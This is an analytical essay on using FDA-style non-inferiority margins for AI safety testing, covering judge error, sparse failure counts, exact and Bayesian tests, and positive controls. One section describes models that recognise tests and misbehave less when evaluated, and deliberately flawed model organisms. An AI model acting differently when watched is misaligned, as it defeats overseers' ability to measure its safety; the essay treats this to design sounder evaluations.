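In October 2018, the FDA asked an advisory committee whether to keep the rule. According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019), members agreed that the rule had been good for patients and doctors and that it needed to change.

They disagreed about independent judging. Supporters said it could prevent false alarms. Others worried it could bias which events were detected and affect how doctors in the trials behaved, and one member thought it might be unnecessary when a trial defines its outcome in advance.

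All the members wanted companies to keep enrolling patients at high risk of heart disease, because trials without them produce too few events. But some warned that results from these patients might not apply to healthier ones, and that focusing narrowly on blocked arteries could miss heart failure and kidney disease.

The committee reached no consensus on the 1.8 and 1.3 limits, but most members wanted to replace the two stages with something simpler. Many supported a single limit before approval, such as 1.5. A trial needs about 256 events to rule out that ratio, roughly twice as many as for 1.8 and less than half as many as for 1.3. With a single limit, patients would no longer take drugs that had met only the 1.8 limit, but approval would be delayed and the final limit would allow more risk than 1.3 does.

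Most members also opposed letting one drug's results count for its whole class, because nobody knew exactly why the drugs were safe or beneficial.

The formal vote was 10–9 in favour of requiring the makers of all new diabetes drugs to rule out an unacceptable increase in heart risk, even without a warning sign. The members disagreed less than the narrow result suggests. Some voted no because of the phrase about warning signs, and BioCentury's *FDA panel backs shifting diabetes CV safety studies to premarket* (2018) attributes the split to a confusing question.

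### The end of the limits

In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and published a draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), which has no ratio limits. The notice in the Federal Register (2020), the US government's official journal, gives the trial results as the reason.

The draft sets minimum amounts of testing instead. Companies should collect at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to a new drug in their main trials, including at least 1,500 patients who take it for a year and 500 who take it for two. The trials should also include at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease, 600 over the age of 65 and 500 with chronic kidney disease, though one patient can count in several groups. Committees must still judge heart events, and the FDA may ask for enough events to rule out a given level of risk when a drug causes concern. The agency dropped the old limits without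 waiting to finalize the draft.

The new approach covers more kinds of patients and harms, but it guarantees less evidence about any one of them. If 3% of patients on the drug have a heart event each year, 4,000 patient-years produce about 120 events. In a healthier group with a rate of 0.5%, the same 4,000 patient-years produce 20. An AI regulator would create the same problem if it required 20,000 test prompts without specifying what ratio the results must rule out.

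### Whether the rule was worth it

Critics can argue that the rule required expensive trials and caught no unsafe drugs. *New Antihyperglycemic Drugs and Heart Failure* reports that more than 160,000 patients enrolled in heart trials of diabetes drugs between 2008 and 2017. In 2016, Smith, Goldfine and Hiatt argued in *Evaluating the cardiovascular safety of new medications for type 2 diabetes* that the FDA should consider a more targeted requirement, because several classes of drug had shown no increase in risk. The concern about rosiglitazone that originally prompted the rule had also weakened. The FDA restricted the drug in 2010, lifted the restrictions in 2013 after researchers re-examined a large trial, and ended its special safety programme for the drug in 2015.

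A screen can be useful even if no drug fails it, because companies may have abandoned risky drugs early, expecting them to fail. A count of completed trials would leave those drugs out. Nine clean results are also weak evidence that dangerous drugs are rare. If one new drug in five were unacceptably risky, nine drugs chosen at random would all be safe about 13% of the time.

The stronger defence of the rule is that the trials produced evidence companies had seldom gathered before. Taylor and Leslie think the trials were worth the expense, largely because they revealed unexpected side effects. Some of this evidence might have appeared without the rule, since a few large heart trials of diabetes drugs predated it, including one of pioglitazone published in 2005. But the earlier approval trials had mostly excluded the patients most likely to have heart attacks, and the FDA could not have learned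 much about heart risk from 18 or 40 events.

On balance, the rule was justified when the FDA introduced it, but the case for applying it to every drug weakened as the results came in. Its greatest benefits were discoveries it was not designed to produce. A regulator adopting a similar limit could decide in advance when to review it, such as after a set number of trials.

### Lessons for AI configurations

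Independent judging is easy to apply to AI systems. Testers can mix the candidate's responses with the reference's, remove the labels and send them to a judge the developer doesn't control. They can also keep every response and have it judged again for other failures, such as privacy breaches in a test designed for dangerous medical advice. The diabetes trials suggest that this second check would be worthwhile, because a system can pass a test for one kind of harm while getting worse on another.

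The advisers were reluctant to generalise from one drug to others in its class, and that caution also applies to compressed AI models. Kaya found that two 4-bit formats affected the same models differently, so approval of one compressed version is poor evidence that another is safe.

Staged margins are useful in fewer cases. If the earlier chatbot and its compressed version both fail 0.1% of the time, observing a combined 122 failures would take about 61,000 prompts for each version, and observing 611 would take about 306,000 each. A developer that can run the larger test in a few days has no reason to release the product first. Staging makes more sense when each test requires hours of work by an AI agent or a human expert, or when the regulator wants to measure failures in real use.

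The 2008 guidance set no deadline for the trial after approval and did not specify what would happen if the trial failed to rule out a risk ratio of 1.3. An AI rule would need to set a deadline and require the developer to return to the reference configuration if the candidate had not met the stricter margin by then. It could also limit the number of users until the candidate met that margin. A developer can switch back a chatbot that runs on its own servers but cannot recall a model whose weights anyone can download, so a model should meet the stricter margin before its weights are released.

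AI testers can run each prompt on both configurations as often as they like, whereas a patient cannot take both treatments from the same starting point. A developer could therefore repeat a test until the candidate passed, so the advance plan that Zhang and colleagues require for repeated testing matters more in AI testing than in medicine.

A drug's formula stays the same throughout a trial of several years, but a developer may replace a chatbot several times in one year. If the stricter test takes longer than the interval between updates, its results will always apply to a version that has already been replaced, and users will only have versions that met the looser margin. A regulator that uses staged margins therefore has to require developers to complete the stricter test before they release the next update.

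## Whether the test could have revealed a worse system

If two chatbots fail equally often in a test, they may be equally safe, or the test may be unable to tell them apart. Medical statisticians call a trial's ability to show a real difference its *assay sensitivity*. Ratio thresholds depend on it, because almost any candidate will pass a test that makes all systems look alike.

### Why a careless test can favour the candidate

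If patients forget their pills or doctors record outcomes carelessly, a drug's benefit over a placebo is harder to detect, and the company testing it may fail to show that it works. In a non-inferiority trial, the same mistakes can help the company. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) warns that a trial without assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective drug from a less effective or ineffective one, may find an ineffective drug non-inferior. It raises the same concern about trials that try to show that a drug is no more harmful than a placebo.

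A worse system is more likely to pass if errors make the two groups' results more alike. A smaller trial makes a pass harder, because its confidence interval is wider. *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2008) lists missed treatment, withdrawals, missing data and patients who switch to the other group's treatment among the errors that make results more alike. Suppose the standard treatment fails in 10% of patients and the new one in 20%, a ratio of 2. If a quarter of each group takes the other group's treatment, the rates become 12.5% and 17.5%, and the ratio drops to 1.4. In an AI test, a software fault that sent some of each system's prompts to the other would also shrink the measured difference between the candidate and the reference.

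Two treatments also look alike when neither works. Fleming gives the example of vancomycin, an antibiotic that some bacteria have become resistant to. In patients with resistant infections, a useless new drug could appear as effective as vancomycin. A safety test has the same problem if its prompts are so mild that even a dangerous chatbot answers them safely.

### How medical trials check

Unlike a trial that finds a difference, a successful non-inferiority trial doesn't show that it could have detected one, so researchers need other evidence. The most direct check is to include a third group of patients who take a placebo. The existing drug should beat the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials. If it doesn't, the trial may be unable to tell a working drug from a placebo, and a new drug's similarity to the existing one means little. The European Medicines Agency wants researchers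 to plan this assessment in the trial protocol.

When a placebo group would be unethical, researchers have to rely on earlier trials. The FDA looks for evidence that similar trials regularly distinguished effective drugs from less effective ones, and that the way the new trial was run did not undermine this ability. In Europe, researchers must compare the new trial with earlier ones on the existing drug's results, the mix of patients, the missing data and the departures from the protocol. This check is weaker than a placebo group because it depends on the constancy assumption, which is that the existing drug has the same effect in the new trial as it had in the earlier ones.

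In some fields, past trials offer little reassurance. The FDA lists depression, anxiety, dementia and seasonal allergies among the conditions for which effective drugs do not regularly beat a placebo, even in well-controlled trials. The European Medicines Agency says that if researchers in such a field can't use a placebo, their only option may be to prove that the new drug is better than the existing one.

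### How judge errors distort a ratio

In an AI safety test, the judge is an obvious place to lose sensitivity. A judge can miss a failure, or it can raise a false alarm by marking a safe response as a failure. Let p be a configuration's true failure rate, d the share of failures that the judge detects, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The test then shows:

apparent failure rate = d × p + f × (1 − p)

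If there are no false alarms, each configuration's apparent rate is d × p. A judge that misses the same share of failures in both configurations leaves the ratio unchanged, because d cancels when the tester divides one rate by the other. False alarms, however, add almost the same amount to both rates, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

In every row of this table, the candidate really fails three times as often as the reference.

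| True failure rates | Failures detected | Safe responses flagged | Apparent failure rates | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 3% | 84% | None | 0.84% and 2.52% | 3.00 |
| 1% and 3% | 84% | 2% | 2.8% and 4.5% | 1.58 |
| 0.1% and 0.3% | 84% | 2% | 2.08% and 2.25% | 1.08 |
| 0.1% and 0.3% | 60% | 0.1% | 0.16% and 0.28% | 1.75 |

The distortion is worst when failures are rare. In the chatbot test, the reference has 20 real failures in 20,000 responses, and a judge with a 2% false-alarm rate adds about 400 false ones. The judge would flag about 416 of the reference's responses and 449 of the candidate's. The 95% interval for the ratio would run from 0.95 to 1.23, so a candidate that fails three times as often as the reference would pass at a margin of 1.5. Running more prompts would only narrow the interval around the wrong ratio. With this judge, the apparent ratio would reach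 1.5 only when the true ratio was almost 14.

MLCommons tunes its judges to miss as few failures as possible and accepts more false alarms in return. This is cautious for an absolute limit, because false alarms only make a system look worse, but it is the wrong priority for a ratio limit on rare failures. The judge in the table's last row misses 40% of failures, yet its apparent ratio of 1.75 is much closer to the true ratio than 1.08 is. Missed failures still widen the interval, because the test counts fewer failures.

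The simplest remedy is to have people check every response the judge flags. In the chatbot example, they would read about 865 responses instead of 40,000. If they made no mistakes, about 17 failures would remain for the reference and 50 for the candidate, which is enough to show that the candidate is worse than the margin allows.

A tester could instead use the judge's error rates to calculate the true failure rates, but the error rates would have to be extremely accurate. If the tester assumed 2% false alarms and the real figure was 2.1%, the calculation would give failure rates of about 0.22% and 0.42%, a ratio of 1.9 instead of 3.

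The risk difference is less vulnerable to shared false alarms. In the table's third row, the true difference of 0.20 percentage points appears as 0.16.

### MLCommons and shared error

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that AILuminate's judge flags many safe responses. They argue that this affects the grades much less because the reference's score has the same bias. Maple and colleagues say more cautiously that relative grading is meant to absorb part of the error that systems share.

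The formula supports this argument for missed failures but not for false alarms. Suppose the judge detects 84% of failures and flags 5% of safe responses. If the reference fails on 2% of prompts and another system fails on 7%, the true ratio is 3.5, which is rated "Poor". The apparent failure rates are 6.6% and 10.5%, giving a ratio of 1.6, which is rated "Fair". The apparent ratio also understates how much safer a system is than the reference. A system that fails on 0.5% of prompts has a true ratio of 0.25 but an apparent ratio of 0.82, and even a perfectly safe system has an apparent failure rate of 5%. A false-alarm rate shared by all systems preserves their ranking but moves their ratios closer to 1, which can change their ratings.

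How much this affects MLCommons' results depends on the judge's actual error rates. Maple and colleagues checked the judge for the October 2026 Jailbreak Benchmark against 859 human-labelled responses to attack prompts. It missed 16.4% of the failures and flagged 37.9% of the safe responses.

The 37.9% figure can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If the judge flagged that share of safe responses everywhere, the average apparent failure rate would be at least 37.9%. The averages were 11.08% on plain prompts and 18.65% on disguised ones, so these are rough upper limits for the judge's average false-alarm rates. For plain prompts about violent crime, the judge flagged only 1.56% of responses, so it can't have raised many false alarms there.

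The labelled responses may have been harder to judge than most. They came from just 15 original prompts, which the researchers combined with ten attacks and gave to 12 systems. The human labels are also uncertain. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and largely agreed on the final verdicts, but one person labelled the rest. These figures do not give the false-alarm rate in the benchmark itself, so nobody can use them to calculate how far the published ratios are from the true ones.

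On plain prompts, apparent failure rates ranged from 1.56% for violent crime to 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, the rates for all 11 kinds of hazard were between 14.78% and 22.66%. A substantial false-alarm rate could explain this narrower range, but so could attacks that work about equally well on every subject.

Judge errors that differ between systems can be more damaging than shared ones. If the judge detects 84% of the reference's failures but only 56% of the candidate's, a true ratio of 1.5 appears as 1. Maple and colleagues say that the judge's error may vary with the length and format of responses, and that relative grading does not remove this part of the error. They dropped one attack from the results after finding that the judge could not assess it properly. For an approval decision, people should label a random sample of each configuration's responses from the test itself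 and calculate the judge's error rates separately for each configuration.

### Easy prompts, refusals and weak models

Even a perfect judge can count only the failures that the prompts provoke. The systems in the Jailbreak Benchmark almost never failed on plain requests about violent crime, but disguising the same requests raised the apparent failure rate to 16.67%. If a candidate became worse only at resisting disguised requests, a test with only plain requests would not reveal the change.

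Testers can screen out prompts that are too easy. Before choosing the benchmark's 264 prompts, Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 candidate prompts on 12 systems and kept only those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. They then favoured prompts that most systems had handled safely, so that an attack could still produce more unsafe responses. This resembles the FDA's requirement that earlier trials were able to tell drugs apart.

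Excessive refusals can also hide a decline in safety. Suppose a candidate refuses 30% of requests, whether or not they are harmful, and fails 1.4 times as often as the reference on the rest. Its overall ratio is 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98. The refusals do prevent some harmful answers, but the developer may later reduce refusals to make the chatbot more useful, and the decline will then appear.

Some developers may train a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the underlying request is harmless. Three of the eight systems in the Jailbreak Benchmark failed less often on disguised prompts than on plain ones. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether the systems had detected the attacks or failed to understand them, or whether the judge had failed to understand the responses. Adding harmless requests in the same disguises would help distinguish between these explanations. MLCommons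 discourages developers from tuning a system to refuse the benchmark's topics and can exclude those who do.

Other systems are safe only because they are incapable. In a pilot test with images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open systems were "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request. Misunderstanding may also explain why attacks that encode a request or use unusual characters succeeded less often in the Jailbreak Benchmark than role-play did, since a model has to decode a hidden request before it can answer it.

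Compression can damage a model's abilities as well as its safeguards. A compressed candidate may pass a test of encoded requests because it can no longer read them, then give dangerous answers when users ask plainly. Likewise, an AI agent may pass a test of long harmful tasks because it can't complete long tasks of any kind. Testers should therefore include harmless tasks of the same form and difficulty. If the candidate does much worse on these than the reference does, a low rate of safety failures on the harmful tasks is weak evidence that its safeguards still work.

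### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave more safely in a test than in ordinary use because it can tell the two apart. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts from tests and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, a model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three families of closed models, the newest did best. These figures measure what models can do when asked, which may differ from what they do unprompted.

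*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from AI companies that models also react to tests unprompted. In one set of experiments, covert misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested and decreased when they introduced such reasoning.

Suspecting a test does not have a consistent effect on how models behave. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, one model acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39% of its other runs, but suspicion did not appear to affect outcomes systematically. In one run, a model reasoned that the correct response might be to refuse, then carried out the instruction anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which the effect's size and direction varied between models, and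 one study that found small effects at most.

If recognising tests reduces both configurations' failures by the same share, the ratio does not change. The ratio becomes inaccurate when only one configuration recognises the test or reacts to it. Suppose a candidate fails twice as often as the reference in ordinary use, but recognises half the test prompts and never fails on those. If the reference recognises none, the measured ratio is 1 instead of 2. A compressed copy probably recognises about as many tests as its original, but a new model generation may recognise more, so comparisons between generations need more care.

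Averaging over more prompts does not solve the problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical models. One always shows a certain behaviour in tests and never in ordinary use, while the other shows it half the time in both. Their average scores are identical if half the situations are test-like and half are ordinary. Testers therefore have to present the same tasks in both test-like and ordinary forms, apply the same judging rules and report the results for each form separately. A regulator could then apply the ratio threshold to results from the more realistic form. However, some tasks exist only as tests and have no realistic form.

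### Adding a system known to be worse

Testers can check for many of these problems at once by adding a *positive control*, a third configuration known to be less safe than the reference. If the test can't show that the control is worse, a pass for the candidate means little.

Drug regulators use positive controls when they check whether a medicine lengthens the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat that doctors measure on an electrocardiogram. Lengthening it can cause dangerous heart rhythms. The EMA's *ICH guideline E14/S7B*, which contains internationally agreed answers to questions about these studies, recommends including a drug known to lengthen the interval. The study must show that this drug has an effect, with the lower end of the confidence interval above zero, and must be able to detect a change of about 5 milliseconds, the amount that concerns regulators.

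A control drug with a very large effect can satisfy the first requirement but not the second, because the study may still be unable to detect an effect of 5 milliseconds. Researchers can then look at times when the drug's effect is smaller, or choose a control whose usual effect is close to 5 milliseconds. In either case, the measured effect should be similar to the drug's usual effect. A smaller one suggests that the study is underestimating changes.

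For an AI test with a margin of 1.5, a suitable control might fail twice as often as the reference. The lower end of the interval for its ratio should be above 1, and the estimate should be reasonably close to 2. In the chatbot example, an accurate judge would find about 40 failures for the control and 20 for the reference, which would put the whole interval above 1. A judge with 84% detection and 2% false alarms would flag about 433 responses for the control and 416 for the reference, giving an interval from 0.91 to 1.19. The control would look no worse than the reference, which would show that the judge is faulty.

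A crude control would not expose the judge's fault. Suppose the tester removes the chatbot's safeguards and the model then fails on 20% of prompts. The faulty judge would flag 18.4% of its responses and 2.1% of the reference's, a ratio of almost 9. The test would appear very sensitive, even though tripling the failure rate would raise the rate of flagged responses by only 8%.

Testers can make a milder control by mixing two systems. If they send a random one in 200 prompts to the model without safeguards and the rest to the reference, the mixture fails on about 0.2% of prompts, twice the reference's rate.

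Mixing changes the number of failures but not their kind. A model without safeguards may give openly dangerous instructions, while a compressed one may put a wrong dose in an otherwise careful medical answer. A judge that catches the instructions could still miss the dose. A control without safeguards also can't show whether the test would catch a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, because the control may fail whether or not it recognises one.

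More specialised controls can cover some of these gaps. Researchers already build *model organisms*, models with a deliberate flaw, to study hidden objectives and deception that survives safety training. A tester could include one that misbehaves only when nothing in its input suggests a test, or one that makes rare medical errors. Each control would show whether the test can detect that flaw, but would provide little evidence about flaws nobody thought to build.

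AILuminate is a partial precedent. Ghosh and colleagues included OLMo 1.0 as a "control" because it was older and less optimised for safety. They used it to show how difficult the benchmark was, but did not say how badly it had to score for the benchmark to count as working. A single older model could show that the benchmark detects large differences, but not that it can distinguish a ratio of 1.5 from a ratio of 1.

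Positive controls can also help regulators approve new judge models. According to the EMA, continuous heart recorders largely replaced older machines in QT studies without formal validation because they performed well in studies with a positive control. An AI regulator could similarly require a new judge model to detect a set of known differences before anyone uses it in an approval test.

The regulator should choose the controls, since a developer has an incentive to pick ones that are easy to detect. If the test fails to detect a control, the regulator should discard the candidate's result, pass or fail, and have the developer repair the test before running it again.

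## Ratios calculated from a handful of failures

A ratio is unreliable if the reference rarely fails, even with good prompts and an accurate judge. For example, a report that a new chatbot fails three times as often as the old one may be based on three failures against one.

### Why small counts make unstable ratios

If a test finds 100 failures on average, repeating it will typically give about 10 more or 10 fewer, an error of 10%. If it finds four on average, repeats will typically differ by about two, an error of 50%. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, so small counts have large relative errors. A ratio contains the errors of two counts. If the candidate fails *a* times and the reference *b* times, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is roughly:

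√(1/a + 1/b)

This is the formula from the earlier chatbot example without the terms for the number of prompts, which hardly matter when failures are rare.

With three failures against one, the standard error of the log ratio is √(1/3 + 1) = 1.15. Multiplying by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of 9.6. The 95% interval therefore runs from 3 ÷ 9.6 to 3 × 9.6, or about 0.3 to 29, so the candidate could be much safer than the reference or far more dangerous.

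| Candidate's failures | Reference's failures | Ratio | 95% interval | Ratio with one more reference failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.31 to 28.8 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 3.0 | 1.47 to 6.14 | 2.7 |
| 300 | 100 | 3.0 | 2.39 to 3.76 | 2.97 |

In the first row, one more reference failure would halve the ratio from 3 to 1.5, and one fewer would make it infinite. One more candidate failure would only raise it to 4.

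Testing the candidate on more prompts doesn't make up for having few reference failures. Suppose the reference has failed four times and the tester knows the candidate's failure rate exactly. The term 1/b alone still puts the upper end of the interval at about 2.7 times the measured ratio, so the candidate would need a measured ratio below about 0.56 to pass at a margin of 1.5.

Small failure counts cause the most trouble for rules that rely on point estimates, as AILuminate's grades do. If two identical configurations average three failures per test and one is chosen in advance as the candidate, it will appear to fail at least 1.5 times as often as the other in about 35% of comparisons, including those where only the candidate fails.

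### Three failures in 192 responses

The Jailbreak Benchmark has a ratio based on only a few failures. On plain prompts about violent crime, the eight systems had a combined failure rate of 1.56%. Each system answered 24 prompts, so this rate corresponds to three failures in 192 responses. The published rates for the other ten hazards also match whole numbers of failures out of 192.

Under attack, the failure rate for violent crime rose to 16.67%, 10.7 times the original rate. The ratio would be 16 if there had been two failures on plain prompts instead of three, and 8 if there had been four.

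| Hazard | Failures on plain prompts | Rate on plain prompts | Rate under attack | Ratio | Ratio with one plain failure fewer or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 3 | 1.56% | 16.67% | 10.7 | 16.0 or 8.0 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 7 | 3.65% | 17.85% | 4.9 | 5.7 or 4.3 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 10 | 5.21% | 14.78% | 2.8 | 3.2 or 2.6 |
| Sexual content | 39 | 20.31% | 17.67% | 0.87 | 0.89 or 0.85 |

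Even if the rate under attack were exact, the three plain failures would give the violent-crime ratio an interval from about 3.5 to 33. The attacks clearly made the systems less safe, but by how much is very uncertain. The uncertainty may be greater than this interval shows, because the formula assumes independent failures. If three systems failed on the same badly worded prompt, the evidence would come from one prompt. A single false alarm by the judge would also lower the ratio from 16 to 10.7.

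Maple and colleagues report the change as a difference of 15.11 percentage points. One more or one fewer plain failure would change that figure by only about half a point. They say the 24 prompts per hazard are the smallest sample in their process and the easiest to enlarge.

The problem is worse for individual systems. Three failures among eight systems mean that at least five systems had none. If the reference had none, ratios to it are undefined for this hazard. If it failed once, a system that failed twice would have a ratio of 2 and a grade of "Fair" because of one additional failure.

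### When neither system fails

If neither the candidate nor the reference fails, their ratio is zero divided by zero. The test still limits how high each failure rate could be. If a system's true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n, so statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. After 20,000 responses without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.015%. (For the stricter 2.5% standard, the bound is about 3.7/n.)

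These bounds don't limit the ratio. If the reference fails once in a million responses and the candidate once in 10,000, the ratio is 100, yet about 13% of tests that run 20,000 prompts on each system would find no failures in either. When neither system has failed, no valid ratio test can pass a candidate, however many prompts the developer has run. The handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, likewise states that studies with no events provide no information about the risk ratio.

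A regulator can still approve the candidate under an absolute limit if the upper bound on its failure rate is low enough. Zero failures in 24 prompts would not be very reassuring, because the true rate could be almost 12%. Overconfidence in negative results is a wider problem in AI testing. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support the policy claims made about them.

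### Adding half a failure

Medical researchers often face zero counts when they pool studies of a rare side effect. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* cites samples of Cochrane reviews in which 30% of pooled analyses included a study with no events in one group. About a third of the reviews had at least one analysis that included a study with no events in either group.

The usual remedy is a *continuity correction*, which adds a small number, typically 0.5, to every count. One failure against none becomes 1.5 against 0.5, a ratio of 3. *Comparative safety profiles of dupilumab and nemolizumab in prurigo nodularis*, which compares two drugs for an itchy skin disease, gives this example and warns that the correction can understate a rare risk. The ratio of 3 comes mostly from the correction, since adding 0.1 instead would have given a ratio of 11.

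When neither system fails and both receive the same number of prompts, the correction gives a ratio of exactly 1, but the interval runs from about 0.02 to 50. The ratio is therefore weak evidence that the two systems are equally safe.

Unequal numbers of prompts can produce a false pass. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 prompts on the reference and 40,000 on the candidate, and neither system fails. The correction adds half a failure to each system, but the candidate's is spread over 40 times as many responses. The ratio is about 0.025, and the upper end of its interval is 1.26. The candidate passes at a margin of 1.5, although the data contain no information about the ratio.

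Other corrections avoid this error by adding more to the larger group. But *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* shows that such choices can decide a result. In an analysis of whether the drug heparin prevents non-fatal blood clots in the lungs, the benefit was statistically significant when researchers left out trials with no events, but not when they included those trials with a correction based on group size.

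Even methods designed for sparse data can disagree. In an example from Cochrane's training slides, three standard pooling methods gave odds ratios of 0.83, 0.86 and 1.06. A regulator should therefore specify the method before testing and should not count a corrected zero as a failure.

### The exact test

An *exact test* needs neither a correction nor the approximate formula. It uses the candidate's share of the failures, treating the total as fixed. If both configurations answer the same number of prompts and the true ratio is 1.5, each failure has a 60% chance of being the candidate's, because 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 1) = 0.6. The candidate passes if its share is so small that a system with a true ratio of 1.5 would do as well at most 2.5% of the time.

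Suppose the margin is 1.5 and the candidate never fails. If the reference fails four times, the chance that all four failures would belong to the reference is 0.4⁴, or 2.56%, which is slightly too high for the candidate to pass. With five reference failures, the chance is 0.4⁵, or 1.02%, and the candidate passes. Even a candidate with a perfect score therefore needs the reference to fail at least five times.

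| Candidate's failures | Fewest reference failures for a pass at 1.5 | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 16 | 0.63 |
| 14 | 20 | 0.70 |

The last row allows the candidate 14 failures when the reference failed 20 times, one fewer than in the earlier chatbot example, because it uses the exact test instead of the approximate formula. The two methods differ much more for very small counts. With three failures against one, the exact interval runs from 0.24 to about 157, while the approximate formula gives 0.31 to 29.

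The exact test is stricter than its nominal error rate suggests. With five failures in total, the candidate passes only if none of them are its own, so a candidate at the margin passes 1% of the time, not 2.5%. This strictness also makes good candidates less likely to pass. If the reference averages three failures per test, it will reach five only about 18% of the time. In the other 82%, even a candidate that never fails will not pass. This is inconvenient for the developer, but the alternative is to approve candidates on almost no evidence.

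### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible ratios before the test, and updates it with the results. The candidate could pass if the updated probability of a ratio below 1.5 is at least 97.5%. This method gives an answer even when neither system fails, but with few failures the answer depends heavily on the prior.

The candidate with no failures needs five reference failures to pass the exact test. It needs four with a common prior that treats every possible split of the failures between the two systems as equally likely. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice intended to add little information, it needs only three.

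If neither system fails, the Jeffreys prior gives an interval from about 0.0015 to 650, which correctly shows that the ratio is unknown. But a developer who is confident that compression rarely affects safety might choose a prior with a 95% probability that the ratio is between 0.68 and 1.48. Under that prior, the probability of a ratio below 1.5 is already about 98%, so the candidate would pass without any testing.

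Cochrane warns in its slides that the choice of prior is very important when events are rare. In the comparison of skin-disease drugs, one Bayesian interval, for swelling, ran from 0.01 to 102.4. It was also difficult to get stable estimates from the models for studies with no events in either group.

A prior can be useful if it is based on real evidence, such as results from many earlier updates made in the same way. Evidence from a different compression format would be less relevant. The regulator should choose the prior, check that a candidate cannot pass on the prior alone, and ask for the result under a more sceptical prior.

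### Asthma inhalers with a margin of 2

US drug regulators used a ratio limit on rare harms when they investigated long-acting beta agonists (LABAs), which keep the airways open in people with asthma. In SMART, an earlier trial, 13 patients on the LABA salmeterol died of asthma, compared with 3 on placebo. The ratio is about 4.3, and the simple formula gives an interval from 1.2 to 15. Even these few deaths were evidence of harm, but they left its size very uncertain.

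Many of the patients in SMART were not taking an inhaled steroid, which treats the inflammation that causes asthma. The FDA wanted to know whether a LABA was still dangerous when taken with one. In 2011 it required manufacturers to run 26-week trials comparing the combination against the steroid alone. The trials counted patients who had a *serious asthma event*, meaning that they died, needed a breathing tube or went to hospital because of asthma. For adults and adolescents, the trials had to rule out a doubling of the risk.

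Lim, in *Update on the Safety of Long Acting Beta Agonists (LABA)*, an FDA presentation, set out the four completed trials side by side.

| Combination tested | Patients with events on the combination | Patients with events on the steroid alone | Hazard ratio and 95% interval | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluticasone and salmeterol | 34 of 5,834 | 33 of 5,845 | 1.03 (0.64 to 1.66) | 2.0 | Pass |
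| Budesonide and formoterol | 43 of 5,846 | 40 of 5,847 | 1.07 (0.70 to 1.65) | 2.0 | Pass |
| Mometasone and formoterol | 39 of 5,868 | 32 of 5,861 | 1.22 (0.76 to 1.94) | 2.0 | Pass |
| Fluticasone and salmeterol, children | 27 of 3,107 | 21 of 3,101 | 1.28 (0.73 to 2.27) | 2.675 | Pass |

Only 67 of the 11,679 patients in the first trial, AUSTRI, had a serious event. Stempel (2016), who reported the results, had expected 87. The simple formula gives almost exactly the published interval using only the counts of 34 and 33.

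AUSTRI passed, but its results were still compatible with a 66% increase in the risk of a serious event. About 5.6 in 1,000 patients on the steroid alone had such an event, so a 66% increase would be almost four more per 1,000 over six months. The combination reduced severe asthma attacks, a broader category that included attacks treated with several days of steroid tablets. About 8% of patients on the combination had a severe attack, compared with 10% on the steroid alone, a difference of about 20 per 1,000. Serious events are worse than most of these attacks, but the reduction in attacks makes the remaining uncertainty about serious events easier to accept.

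The mometasone trial passed narrowly. By the simple formula, two more patients with serious events in the combination group would have raised the upper end of the interval above 2.

The children's trial had a looser margin than the adult trial, and Stempel (2016) acknowledged that the investigators chose it partly because of the required sample size and duration. The trial passed without ruling out a doubling of the risk, and it would have failed at the adult margin. At the upper end of the interval, almost nine more children per 1,000 would have a serious event over six months. The European Medicines Agency's objection to margins chosen for feasibility therefore applies here. The benefit was also less certain than in adults, because the interval for severe attacks ran from 0.73 to 1.01.

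In December 2017 the FDA removed from the combined inhalers its most prominent warning about asthma deaths (FDA, 2017). It acknowledged that the trials were not designed to show that the combination caused no increase in risk. Across the three adult trials, 116 patients had events on the combination and 105 on the steroid alone. The pooled ratio was 1.10, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.44. This ruled out a doubling of risk much more firmly than any single trial did, but an increase of 40% was still possible.

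Almost all of these events were hospital stays, but the original concern was deaths. Busse (2018) combined the three adult trials with a fourth, which Novartis had stopped early because it was withdrawing its drug from the US market. Only 4 of the 36,010 patients needed a breathing tube or died of asthma, two in each group. With two events in each group, the exact confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.07 to 14, so the data can't rule out a tenfold increase in the most serious outcomes.

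Busse nevertheless described the findings as support for non-inferiority on death and intubation, but four patients are far too few to show that. The paper's second conclusion, that future trials are unlikely to measure this risk precisely, fits the data better. Deaths were still rare in both groups, which is reassuring in absolute terms.

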